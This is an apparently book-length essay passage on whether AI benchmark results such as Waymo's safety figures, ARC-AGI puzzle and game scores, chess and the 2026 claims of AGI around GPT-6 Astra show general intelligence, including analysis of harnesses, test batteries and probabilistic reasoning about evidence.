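Most driving is routine, and the hard part is handling rare events that no handbook covers. In 2015 Chris Urmson, who then led Google's self-driving project, described one of its cars meeting a woman in an electric wheelchair who was chasing a duck in circles on the road. The car slowed down and drove on safely. In traffic, caution can often make up for not understanding a situation. Here the car only had to detect that something was moving unpredictably and keep clear of it, without working out why anyone would chase a duck.

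Google's project became Waymo, which by the end of 2025 was carrying paying passengers with nobody in the driver's seat in parts of Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo compared the cars' first 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with estimates for human drivers in the same areas. The cars had 85 percent fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death, and 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

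The company was assessing its own product, but the differences are too large to dismiss easily. The mileage is too small to compare deaths alone. Americans have about 1.3 road deaths per 100 million miles, so at that rate 56.7 million miles would produce 0.7 deaths.

The cars drove all those miles under helpful conditions. Waymo maps each area in detail before opening service there, and the cars stay inside it. When the driving software reaches no clear decision, it can also send a query to remote staff, who give advice but do not steer.

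On December 20, 2025, a power failure turned off traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But they sometimes asked remote staff for confirmation first, which had worked well enough when surprises came one at a time. This outage affected the whole fleet, and so many cars asked at once that the staff fell behind. Stopped cars blocked traffic, and Waymo suspended the service.

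Each of these aids narrows the original task. A person who learned to drive in Phoenix can also drive in Lisbon, while a Waymo car cannot leave its mapped area. Remote help matters more, because driving was called AI-complete due to unusual situations, and the system passes some of them to people. Waymo's service resembles Shahaf and Amir's human-assisted machines, so a fair measure of progress would include how often the cars request help.

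The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) lists Waymo's crash comparisons among the benchmarks for abilities outside text. These comparisons are good evidence that a machine that can do little else can drive in a city more safely than most people, as long as it can call a person for help. It is still an open question whether driving anywhere without help would require general intelligence.

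### A test made of new puzzles

Streets are poor places to test how a car copes with unfamiliar situations, because researchers cannot control which surprises occur or what the car's developers have prepared for. In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet proposed a more controlled test in "On the Measure of Intelligence". Chollet defined intelligence as efficiency at acquiring new skills. He argued that skill itself is not intelligence, because developers can give a system skill through training data or build it in. If one person takes 100 hours to reach a certain strength at chess and another takes 10,000, they are equally skilled, but the first learned far more efficiently.

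To compare learners fairly, a test has to control for what they already know and how much they have practiced. Chollet's Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (now called ARC-AGI-1) consists of puzzles on colored grids of up to 30 by 30 cells. As in Bongard problems, the solver must find a rule from a few examples. The puzzles rely only on basic ideas such as objects, counting and simple geometry, and every puzzle has a different rule.

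Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, describe a puzzle from ConceptARC, an easier set in the same format. Each demonstration is a pair of grids, before and after a change. Suppose the first demonstration starts with a green bar at the top, a magenta bar in the middle and a light blue bar at the bottom, and ends with only the magenta bar. The rule could be to keep magenta shapes, to keep the single middle shape, or to remove the top and bottom shapes.

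Suppose the second demonstration begins with four shapes, none of them magenta, and ends with only the middle two. Only the third rule fits both demonstrations. The solver then applies it to a new grid and must get every cell right.

Machines did poorly on these puzzles for years. The winner of a 2020 contest solved about 20 percent by trying huge numbers of programs assembled from handwritten parts, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026). The foundation, which Chollet set up with the entrepreneur Mike Knoop, now runs the tests. In the 2024 contest, the best score was 53.5 percent, from models that kept training on each puzzle's demonstrations during the test. Soon afterward, a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 88 percent on a different set of puzzles.

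ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has puzzles with several steps. They take people about 300 seconds each, compared with 30 for those in the original test, ARC-AGI-1. The winning entry in the 2025 contest scored 24 percent. By November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* showed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 95.8 percent on ARC-AGI-2. Ten entries in the same table all score 98.5 percent on ARC-AGI-1, so that test is saturated.

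*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people scored 97 and 98 percent on the private puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, but Beger and colleagues cite a human average of 64 percent on a somewhat easier public set. For ARC-AGI-2, "100 percent solvable" means that at least two people solved each puzzle, not that anyone solved them all.

High machine scores are also ambiguous. A developer can have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning. The supposedly new puzzles in the test will then resemble ones the model has practiced.

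The ARC Prize Foundation believes that models have had practice with puzzles like those in ARC-AGI, whether or not developers intended it. While Google's Gemini 3 was working on a puzzle, its reasoning correctly matched 3 with green and 6 with magenta, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor its color code. This shows that the model knew the format well, but not how much of its score came from practice, which is the important question under Chollet's definition of intelligence.

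### Right answers and right rules

A correct grid does not show which rule produced it, so Beger and colleagues asked models for both the grid and the rule on ConceptARC's 480 puzzles, which cover 16 simple concepts such as "inside and outside". They tested OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, and compared the models with people from an earlier study. The models received the colors as digits, as in most ARC tests, and could run Python programs. The researchers judged whether each rule fitted the demonstrations and whether it expressed the intended idea.

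| Solver | Correct grids (percent) | Correct grids with an unintended or wrong rule (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6 | about 27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4 | about 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0 | about 19 |
| People | 73 | about 7 |

In one puzzle, the input is a row of colors, each coded as a number, and the answer is the color in the middle. Claude's rule was to find the values that appear least often, sort them and return the second smallest. This works for 1 4 6, where the second smallest value is also in the middle, but for 7 2 9 it would give 7 instead of 2. Claude got the test row right even though its rule depends on the arbitrary numbering of the colors.

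The comparison with people is less clear than it looks in the table. People saw colored pictures, so they could not have used the digits as a shortcut. The researchers also could not classify the rules behind about 19 percent of people's correct answers. If all of those rules were unintended or wrong, the human figure would be 26 percent, about the same as o3's. That is unlikely, but the true figure could well be above 7 percent.

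When the models received pictures instead of digits, accuracy alone underestimated their understanding rather than overestimating it, because they sometimes understood a puzzle and then failed to fill in the grid correctly. o3 produced the correct grid for only 29.2 percent of the puzzles but stated the intended rule for 40.0 percent. For Gemini, the figures were 5.8 and 23.5 percent.

All three models are now several generations old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones. The method is still useful because a rule that works only by accident will fail when circumstances change, and coping with such changes is the ability being tested.

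### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched on March 25, 2026 (*Announcing ARC-AGI-3*, 2026), replaces the puzzles with small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colors; depending on the game, they can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. They aren't told what the keys do or what counts as winning. In the original prompt, models were told only that they were playing a game, that their goal was to win, and how to reply.

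The player has to find out how each game works by acting and watching what happens. The first level is easy and teaches the basic idea, which later levels combine with others. A player who wins one level through a false rule that happens to work will probably get stuck on the next. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols such as keys. Most are private, and the designers made these harder than the 25 public games and deliberately different from them.

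The score depends on the number of actions. Ten people tried each game, and the baseline for a level is roughly the median number of actions among those who completed it. If the baseline is *h* actions and the machine uses *a*, the machine's score for the level is

(*h*/*a*)<sup>2</sup>,

with a cap on the credit for beating the baseline. A machine that needs 20 actions where people need 10 scores 25 percent, and one that needs 100 scores 1 percent. Thinking costs nothing, because only moves in the game count as actions.

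Later levels count more toward the score. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1 to 5, which add up to 15. A machine that needs as many actions as people on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40 percent. If it uses twice as many actions as people on those three levels, it scores 10 percent.

The announcement said that humans score 100 percent, but this again means only that some people can solve each game. A game qualified if at least two of its ten testers finished it. OpenAI later estimated from the game records that the average tester would score 48 percent on the public games.

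People were far ahead of AI models on ARC-AGI-3 at first. Four leading models scored between 0.1 and 0.5 percent at its launch, and ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43 percent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 percent for Opus 4.7. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30 percent in July. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two September scores for GPT-6 Astra, 62.7 and 99.9 percent.

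### One model, two scores

The two scores come from different harnesses, the software that controls what a model sees, remembers and can do during a test. ARC Prize's standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The other, the provider adapter, uses OpenAI's features to preserve the model's private reasoning between requests and to summarize long conversations.

In July, OpenAI had complained in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the standard setup discarded the private reasoning of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol after every move. The model could see its past moves and brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the setup also dropped the oldest part. Keeping the reasoning and summarizing old material raised the model's score on the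 public games from 13.3 to 38.3 percent.

ARC Prize replied, according to The Decoder, that a standard setup without any company's special settings makes comparisons fair. It now publishes scores both with and without such settings. The table shows GPT-6 Astra's results on private games at each level of reasoning the testers allowed.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness (percent) | Provider adapter (percent) |
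|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

The two famous numbers are the best results from each harness, achieved at different levels of effort. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* attributes the gap between them to the harness. ARC Prize's table supports this. Astra did better with the adapter and no reasoning than with the standard harness and maximum reasoning, so memory made more difference in these games than extra reasoning.

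ARC Prize originally objected to harnesses because people can build their own solutions into them. In early tests, researchers designed harnesses around three public games and then tried them on the others. With one of these harnesses, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0 to 97.1 percent on a variant of one game but stayed at 0 on another. Such a high score partly measures the intelligence of the people who wrote the harness.

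The provider adapter is different because it contains no advice about the games. OpenAI uses the same memory features in its ordinary products, and the human testers could also remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier. The 99.9 percent figure is therefore the better measure of whether a machine can learn these games as efficiently as people. The standard harness compares models using the same minimal interface, and ARC Prize maintains that a future AGI should succeed even with that interface.

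The harness, the interface between a model and the test, can change how models rank. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent with the adapter but 70.3 percent with the standard harness, where Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 81.2 percent. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5 percent with the adapter and 49.8 percent with the standard harness. A claim about what a model can do is therefore incomplete unless it names the harness, and low scores from a harness that discards reasoning are weak evidence that a model cannot learn.

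### How the machines play

In the standard harness, Astra kept notes on each game in a compact code of its own, recording the positions of objects, the rules found so far and the moves still to make. When ARC Prize gave it a separate harness in which it could run programs, it wrote new tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a program for finding routes, then added one for combat when it met the guards and another for predicting their patrols. It checked the predictions against what happened.

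With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and 51.7 percent fewer on average. By this measure, it learned the games more efficiently than the people who solved them. ARC Prize had expected machines to need much more exploration than people, even when they won.

People are more efficient by other measures, such as cost. The 99.9 percent run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid its testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. Counting actions is still reasonable, because Chollet's definition concerns how much experience a learner needs. But it ignores thinking time, which would matter in situations that, unlike these games, can change while the player thinks.

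Much smaller systems can also do well. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a contest entry that ran an openly available model for nine hours on a single graphics card, without internet access. The entry tested guesses about a game in short bursts of moves and kept files of the rules it had confirmed, the guesses it had ruled out and programs it could reuse. It scored 75.56 percent on ARC-AGI-3's public leaderboard. Frieder attributes the score to a combination of many design choices, including some training on records of the system's own play, though never on the test games.

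ARC Prize calls Astra's result a major milestone but does not claim it is AGI. At launch, it had warned that saturating the benchmark would not prove that anyone had achieved AGI. The benchmark's games have a fixed format, the same action always has the same effect, and each level has a definite way to win. A driver in a blackout has none of these advantages and must decide while traffic keeps moving.

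According to Faisal, ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. It is meant to test whether machines can invent new ideas, not just discover rules that a game designer has written.

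## Does solving one of these tasks show general intelligence?

On at least one test of each of the six tasks, a machine now does as well as some group of people. Anyone who concludes from such a result that the machine has general intelligence is relying on this argument:

1. Only a system with general intelligence can do the task.
2. This system does the task.
3. Therefore, this system has general intelligence.

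If a task requires general intelligence and a system can do the task, then the system has general intelligence. But "the task" has to mean the same thing in both premises. If it means a whole open-ended activity, such as understanding anything anyone might say, it plausibly requires general intelligence, but no finite test can fully establish that a system can do it. A high score does establish that a system can do a particular benchmark, but the benchmark may be much easier than the activity it samples, so the claim that it requires general intelligence needs a new defense.

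### The six tasks compared

| Task | Why people called it AI-complete | Tests that stood in for it | What happened | What kind of system did it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing test | The interrogator can ask about anything | Five-minute typed chats | Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 over the real person in 73 percent of games | General language model with a persona prompt |
| Natural language | Working out what a sentence means takes knowledge of the world | Winograd schemas, GLUE, SuperGLUE | Machines passed the human averages on GLUE in 2019 and SuperGLUE in 2020 | Language models fine-tuned for the tests |
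| Vision | Interpreting a scene takes knowledge and reasoning | ImageNet, CAPTCHAs, Humanity's First Exam | Machines passed the human figure on ImageNet in 2015; the best models now get 96 to 98 percent on the exam | Specialized networks at first, general vision-language models later |
| Bongard problems | The rules can be about anything visible | Bongard's hundred puzzles, newer sets with photographs | One system solved 51 of 99; casual solvers averaged 47 percent, and students did much better | General model that also writes small programs |
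| Reviewing articles | It combines reading, checking, background knowledge and judgment | Ratings by authors and editors, planted errors, choices between proposals | Machines gave good advice and found many errors, but chose between proposals poorly | General models with detailed instructions and tools |
| Unfamiliar situations | Nobody can store the right responses in advance | ARC-AGI puzzles and games, city driving | GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3; Waymo's cars crash less often than people do | General model for the games, specialized system with remote helpers for driving |

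Specialized systems have beaten people only at restricted versions of these tasks, such as sorting photographs into 1,000 categories or driving inside a mapped area. No specialized system has done everything that "vision" or "understanding language" covers. The table therefore shows that premise 1 is false for several benchmarks, but not whether it is true for the full activities.

### Chess

Chess has no such gap between the test and the task, because the task is simply to win games. In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". Hofstadter went further in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), predicting that no program that only played chess would ever beat everyone. He thought a program that could beat everyone would have general intelligence, and might say that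 it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry.

IBM's Deep Blue lost a match to the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1996 and won the rematch in 1997. Like other chess programs of its day, it worked by search. It tried each legal move, each reply to it, each answer to that reply and so on, and scored the positions it reached with a formula. It then worked backward, assuming that each side would choose its best move. Simon and Munakata (1997), in *AI Lessons*, put Deep Blue's speed at about 100 million positions a second, or 18 billion in the three minutes it had for an average move. Simon, who had helped write the 1958 remark, complained with Munakata that IBM talked almost entirely about the hardware and avoided the subject of AI.

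In *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, written between Deep Blue's two matches against Kasparov, Davis already considered Hofstadter's prediction thoroughly disproved. Deep Blue could only produce the next move. It could not answer questions about what checkmate was or whether a bishop on a black square could ever reach a white one. Davis still thought Hofstadter was right about something deeper, because Kasparov had won the first match by stepping back from the game and working out where the program was weak. Deep Blue won the rematch, so this argument no longer held for chess. Davis had allowed for that possibility, and held that a reasoner able to step back in this way would still be far more adaptable than one that could not.

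Skill at chess is good evidence of intelligence in a person, so it was natural to mistake it for evidence of intelligence in a machine. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, points out that nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it, using abilities that would also help them learn many other things. With Deep Blue, IBM's engineers did the learning and built the result into the machine. Chollet concludes that "there is no task X such that skill at X demonstrates intelligence", except the task of acquiring new skills across a broad range.

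### How a narrow system can pass

Deep Blue won at chess by a method that suits little else. The networks that won the ImageNet contests and the programs that solved CAPTCHAs were also special-purpose systems, although they learned from examples. People tend to overlook such methods because they don't use them. Nobody can examine 100 million chess positions a second, so before computers it was easy to believe that strong play required insight.

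A system can also pass because of an enormous amount of practice. DeepMind's AlphaZero, which taught itself chess in 2017, played about 44 million games against itself in training. Someone who played ten games a day for 50 years would play 182,500. AlphaZero had no handwritten chess strategy, and the same method worked for Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. But it had to train separately for each game, and learning one did not help it with the others.

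A heavily trained system may still be general. Language models are trained on far more text than any person has read, and can then learn some new tasks from a single paragraph of instructions. But heavy training makes a high score harder to interpret, because the score no longer shows how well the system would do on tasks it had not practiced.

Even without a special method or unusual practice, a system may pass because the benchmark covers less than the task. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, who believe that AGI already exists, support this point in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023). They note that when a person passes a law or medical exam, we assume the person is competent at a range of related work. That assumption is unsafe for a model, because developers often tune models to the exact types of question on the exam. The models of 2023 could pass such exams but were not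 fully qualified to be lawyers or doctors.

### How much a pass should change a belief

A weaker version of the argument assumes only that narrow systems rarely pass a given test, since few people would insist that they never could. Probability theory can then show how strongly a pass suggests general intelligence. The numbers in the following example are invented.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 systems have general intelligence and the other 900 are narrow. Before any test, a randomly chosen system has a 10 percent chance of being general. If general systems pass the test 90 percent of the time, 90 of them pass.

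If narrow systems pass 1 percent of the time, 9 of them pass as well. Of the 99 systems that pass, 90 are general, so a pass raises the probability to 90/99, or 91 percent. If narrow systems pass 50 percent of the time, 450 of them pass, and the probability rises only to 90/540, or 17 percent. In general,

odds after a pass = odds before × (pass rate of general systems / pass rate of narrow systems).

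Here the odds before the test are 1 to 9. Multiplying by 0.90/0.01 gives 10 to 1, and multiplying by 0.90/0.50 gives 1 to 5.

| Pass rate of narrow systems | Belief before the test | Belief after a pass | Belief after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 10 percent | 91 percent | 1.1 percent |
| 50 percent | 10 percent | 17 percent | 2.2 percent |

A general system does equally well in both cases, so the difference in the strength of the evidence depends entirely on how likely a narrow system is to pass. That probability is hard to know in advance. In 1979, many people would have put it near zero for chess. It also rises when a benchmark becomes famous, because developers build or train systems specifically for it. The same score is therefore stronger evidence of general intelligence on a new private test than on one that has been public for years.

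In both rows, a failure greatly lowers the belief that the system is general, but only because the example assumes that general systems nearly always pass. People recruited online failed Bongard's original puzzles more than half the time, so failing a test like that is weak evidence against a machine's general intelligence.

### Progress across many tasks at once

Solving one task may be weak evidence of general intelligence, but recent programs have solved far more than one. If conversation, vision, programming and reviewing all draw on the same knowledge and reasoning, a machine that acquired them should improve at all four. Broadly, this has happened. Ten years ago, the best program for recognizing photographs and the best one for translating text could not do each other's jobs. Now a single model, GPT-6 Astra, has learned ARC-AGI-3's games, gets 96.8 percent on Humanity's First Exam,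 holds conversations and writes software. People who called these tasks AI-complete would have expected something like this, but people who thought each task needed its own method would not.

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig concluded in 2023 that the most important parts of AGI had arrived. They argued that the leading models were general in five respects: topics, tasks, kinds of input, languages, and the ability to follow new instructions. They gave the most weight to the last of these. For example, a user can make up the word "equiantonyms" for pairs of opposites with the same number of letters, and ask for some. A model that answers "love" and "hate" has done a task that its designers never planned for. This is at least a modest form of the skill acquisition that Chollet exempts from his rule.

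"Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here" argues that large language models are early examples of AGI, even though they make simple mistakes in arithmetic and invent citations. It compares them to the ENIAC of 1945, which was slow and unreliable, yet people recognize it as the first general-purpose electronic computer because it could run any kind of program. The article also rejects the objection that a real AGI would have to work in a particular way, such as by manipulating symbols. If passing a test is not enough to show general intelligence, the test needs improving.

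Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of current AI, responded within about a week to the claim that AGI had arrived. In *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (2023), he compared it with the 1960s hope of solving vision in a summer. But the claim has since gained support. Johnson, writing for the University of California, reports that four San Diego scholars from the humanities, social sciences and data science argued in a Comment invited by *Nature* that AGI had already arrived.

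AI systems may also have improved on many tasks together because companies worked on all of them at once. Companies trained larger models on more text, code and images, and added practice for each kind of task that customers wanted or benchmarks tested. Scores could therefore rise together even if the tasks had little to do with one another. To separate the explanations, researchers can check whether training on one task helps with another. Some results suggest that it does. Practice on WinoGrande's pronoun problems improved a model's score on questions about cause and effect, and a text-only language model solved puzzles about photographs when another model described the photographs to it.

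### Uneven abilities

The same models still have very uneven abilities. According to OpenAI's figures, collected by the AGI Society, GPT-6 Astra scores 97.6 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. It scores 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary computer programs, and 57.9 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at a command line. Percentages on different tests are not directly comparable, but the difficulty of FrontierMath makes the contrast sharper. Hardly any human could score well on it, and a person who could would normally be able to use a spreadsheet too.

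Uneven abilities alone do not rule out general intelligence. People have them too, and someone who cannot recognize faces may be a fine engineer. How much the gaps matter depends on the definition. *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* requires competence at a very wide range of tasks, and the evidence that AI models meet that standard was good in 2023 and is better now. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023) sets a higher standard, describing AGI as a system at least as capable as a human at most tasks. Nobody has tested any model on a fair sample of human tasks.

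The uneven abilities of current models are a more serious problem for inferring general intelligence from a single task. A high score on one task is a reason to expect high scores on others only if the abilities involved are correlated, as they tend to be in people. In current models they are partly correlated, with large exceptions that nobody predicted from the models' successes.

### Moving the goalposts

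When a machine passes a test, critics often respond that the test never required intelligence. Chollet quotes the writer Pamela McCorduck, who complained that every such advance met "a chorus of critics" saying it was not thinking. On this view, the critics decide their conclusion in advance and give up premise 1 whenever a machine satisfies premise 2.

The critics can reply that Deep Blue taught them that a narrow system could play chess at the highest level. In terms of the invented example, it moved chess from the first row of the table to the second. Anyone who had counted on chess as evidence of general intelligence should then have counted on it less, and it was reasonable to look for a better test. Chollet agrees with the critics. He thinks people who complain about moving goalposts confuse the intelligence of the researchers who built the program with the program they produced.

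This reply works when critics can identify a narrow system or a shortcut that was enough to pass the test, as they can for chess, ImageNet and the Winograd schema about the tree and the roof. It is weaker for the Turing test because GPT-4.5 was not a narrow system built to pass it, although Jones and Bergen did choose its persona for that purpose. The complaint is fair when critics dismiss every result without identifying what went wrong and never say beforehand what result would convince them.

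Some test designers openly change their tests as AI improves. ARC Prize says it aims to measure the "residual gap" between current AI and AGI, so each time models close one gap, it looks for another. This is useful for research, but it means a perfect score on any one version will never settle whether a system has general intelligence.

The standard for general intelligence can also shift in machines' favor. According to Musser, the field used to redraw the boundary between people and machines after each advance to keep them apart, whereas the leading companies now try to erase it. Agüera y Arcas instead sees the standard rising, and told Musser that many people who say "AGI" today mean superintelligence or even consciousness.

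### The claims of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI, "For me personally, I do think we're there," according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived*. Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that he left it to users to decide whether Astra met the definition. He was less definite in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, where he said that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold for AGI. He added that OpenAI had once expected a moment that everybody would recognize, but it had not turned out that way.

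Three days after the launch, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, posted "AGI has arrived." It was his second such announcement of the year (TechSpot, 2026). After he said "We've achieved AGI" in March, Kahn (2026) pointed out in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'* that nobody could agree on what the term meant. Fortune (2026) reports that Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive, since OpenAI had trained Astra on Nvidia's chips. Huang gave no evidence for his claim, and an incentive is a good reason to ask for some, though it does not make the claim false.

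The AGI Society pointed out that neither executive had named a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. It therefore compared Astra's results with tests that researchers had proposed. These include the Lovelace Test, in which a machine has to create something its designers cannot explain; the Nilsson Employment Test, in which it has to do the jobs people are paid for; and the Wozniak Coffee Test, in which a robot has to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. Many of these tests had not been given to Astra. For Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace Test, the evidence came from earlier GPT models.

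The comparison also raises the question of which system deserves the credit. In the same month, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI, an internal model stronger than Astra found the proof, and Astra put it into a form a computer could check. The AGI Society cautions that abilities spread over several systems are not the same as one system that has them all.

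Outside experts made similar points about inferring AGI from test results. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, told the Australian Computer Society's magazine, Information Age, that ARC-AGI-3 measures one specific part of general intelligence. He doubted that there would ever be a single test for AGI, because AGI is meant to be general. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports researchers' warnings that Astra's record scores depended on heavily optimized prompts. This is not convincing for ARC-AGI-3, because the setup that produced the 99.9 percent score gave the model no advice about the games.

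Two AI researchers who had worked on AGI long before the companies adopted the term also had doubts. Ben Goertzel told Musser that Astra did nothing he could not do, only faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. The first remark is an odd objection to a claim of human-level intelligence, because a machine that could do everything Goertzel can do would satisfy most definitions of AGI. His second objection is stronger, although the Navier–Stokes proof, if it is correct, suggests that OpenAI's unreleased models have at least some of the creativity he found missing.

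Joscha Bach's complaint about how much current systems have to read is about efficiency. He expects a truly intelligent system to be more compact than a person and to learn much better. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 only partly address this complaint. It learned the games in fewer moves than people did, but only after training on vastly more data than a person encounters in a lifetime. Bach's standard is also above human level, so people would fail it by definition.

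### Batteries of tests

Requiring a system to pass many different tests makes a narrow system less likely to succeed. With the invented numbers above, passing a test that half of all narrow systems pass raises the probability of general intelligence from 10 to only 17 percent. Passing ten such tests would raise it to 98 percent, provided that passing one test did not make a narrow system more likely to pass the next. If a single kind of training enables narrow systems to pass all ten, then ten passes are only slightly stronger evidence of general intelligence than one.

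Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, published a bet of this kind on December 30, 2024. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, bet that AI would be able to do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. Four are tasks for ordinary adults:

- follow a new film and explain its plot and characters
- do the same for a new novel
- write short biographies and obituaries without made-up facts
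- learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours

Two of the tasks require expert skill: writing persuasive legal briefs that cite only real cases, and writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description. The other four are at the limit of human ability: writing prize-worthy books, writing prize-worthy screenplays, making Nobel-caliber discoveries, and converting published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

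If Brundage wins, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity, and if Marcus wins, Brundage will give $20,000, so Brundage needs a 91 percent chance of winning to break even. To guard against narrow solutions, the rules forbid using ten completely separate systems, require that adapting a system to a task be affordable, and let the judges consider how general the systems are. Both men agreed that eight successes would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI.

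The bet is still open. The forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI* quotes Marcus as writing when Astra launched that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. His assessment seems too strict for the tenth task now that Astra has formalized the Navier–Stokes proof, though the bet requires success on all 20 of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics. ARC-AGI-3 is close to the video game task, but its games are much simpler than most commercial ones.

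Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts. Marcus had helped to write a definition of AGI but, when Huang spoke, turned to the bet's ten tasks, several of which look more like tests of superintelligence. The bet is ten months older than the definition, which weakens part of this charge. But the tasks are hard, and no single person could do eight of them. A failure would therefore be weak evidence against general intelligence, although a pass would be impressive. If a general system had a 20 percent chance of passing and a narrow one had none, a failure would lower a 10 percent belief that a system is general only to 8 percent.

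*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), which Marcus helped to write, sets a more ordinary standard. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides this standard into separate abilities using Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists derived from a century of test results by working out which scores tend to rise and fall together. Its test battery covers ten abilities, each worth 10 points, and a score of 100 means AGI.

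| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Many of the questions are easy for people, such as whether making a sandwich takes longer than baking bread. GPT-5 scored zero on storing new memories, which includes recalling a story after a delay and applying a user's corrections in later conversations. There seem to be no scores for newer models. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) still uses the 2025 figures. Those figures are out of date for a field in which ARC-AGI-3 scores rose from below 1 percent to 99.9 percent within six months.

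*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to averaging the battery's scores, because strength in one area can hide the complete absence of another. A system with full marks in nine abilities and no long-term memory would score 90 percent. One alternative is the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root. It would give that system zero, but it also behaves strangely near zero. Raising the memory score to just 1 percent would lift the total to 63 percent.

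Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, also doubts that a system unable to keep new information from one session to the next can be generally intelligent, whatever its total. He says that models "fake persistence" by using very long inputs or looking things up in outside storage. Brockman took the opposite view in his interview, saying that whether a system changes its internal connections or writes notes to itself is a detail. Brockman's view is more convincing as long as the notes do the same job, because people also rely on diaries and calendars. A fair test would let the system keep its notes for several weeks and then check whether it had learned what a new employee would in that time.

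*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the battery for fixing its ten abilities in advance, so that nobody can declare success on a favorable few. But the battery does not require a system to cope with unfamiliar conditions. Its questions also come from tests designed for people, and a person who can remember one story can probably remember others. A developer could train a model for each of the ten parts, and the resulting score of 100 would raise the same doubt as passing a single task, though less strongly.
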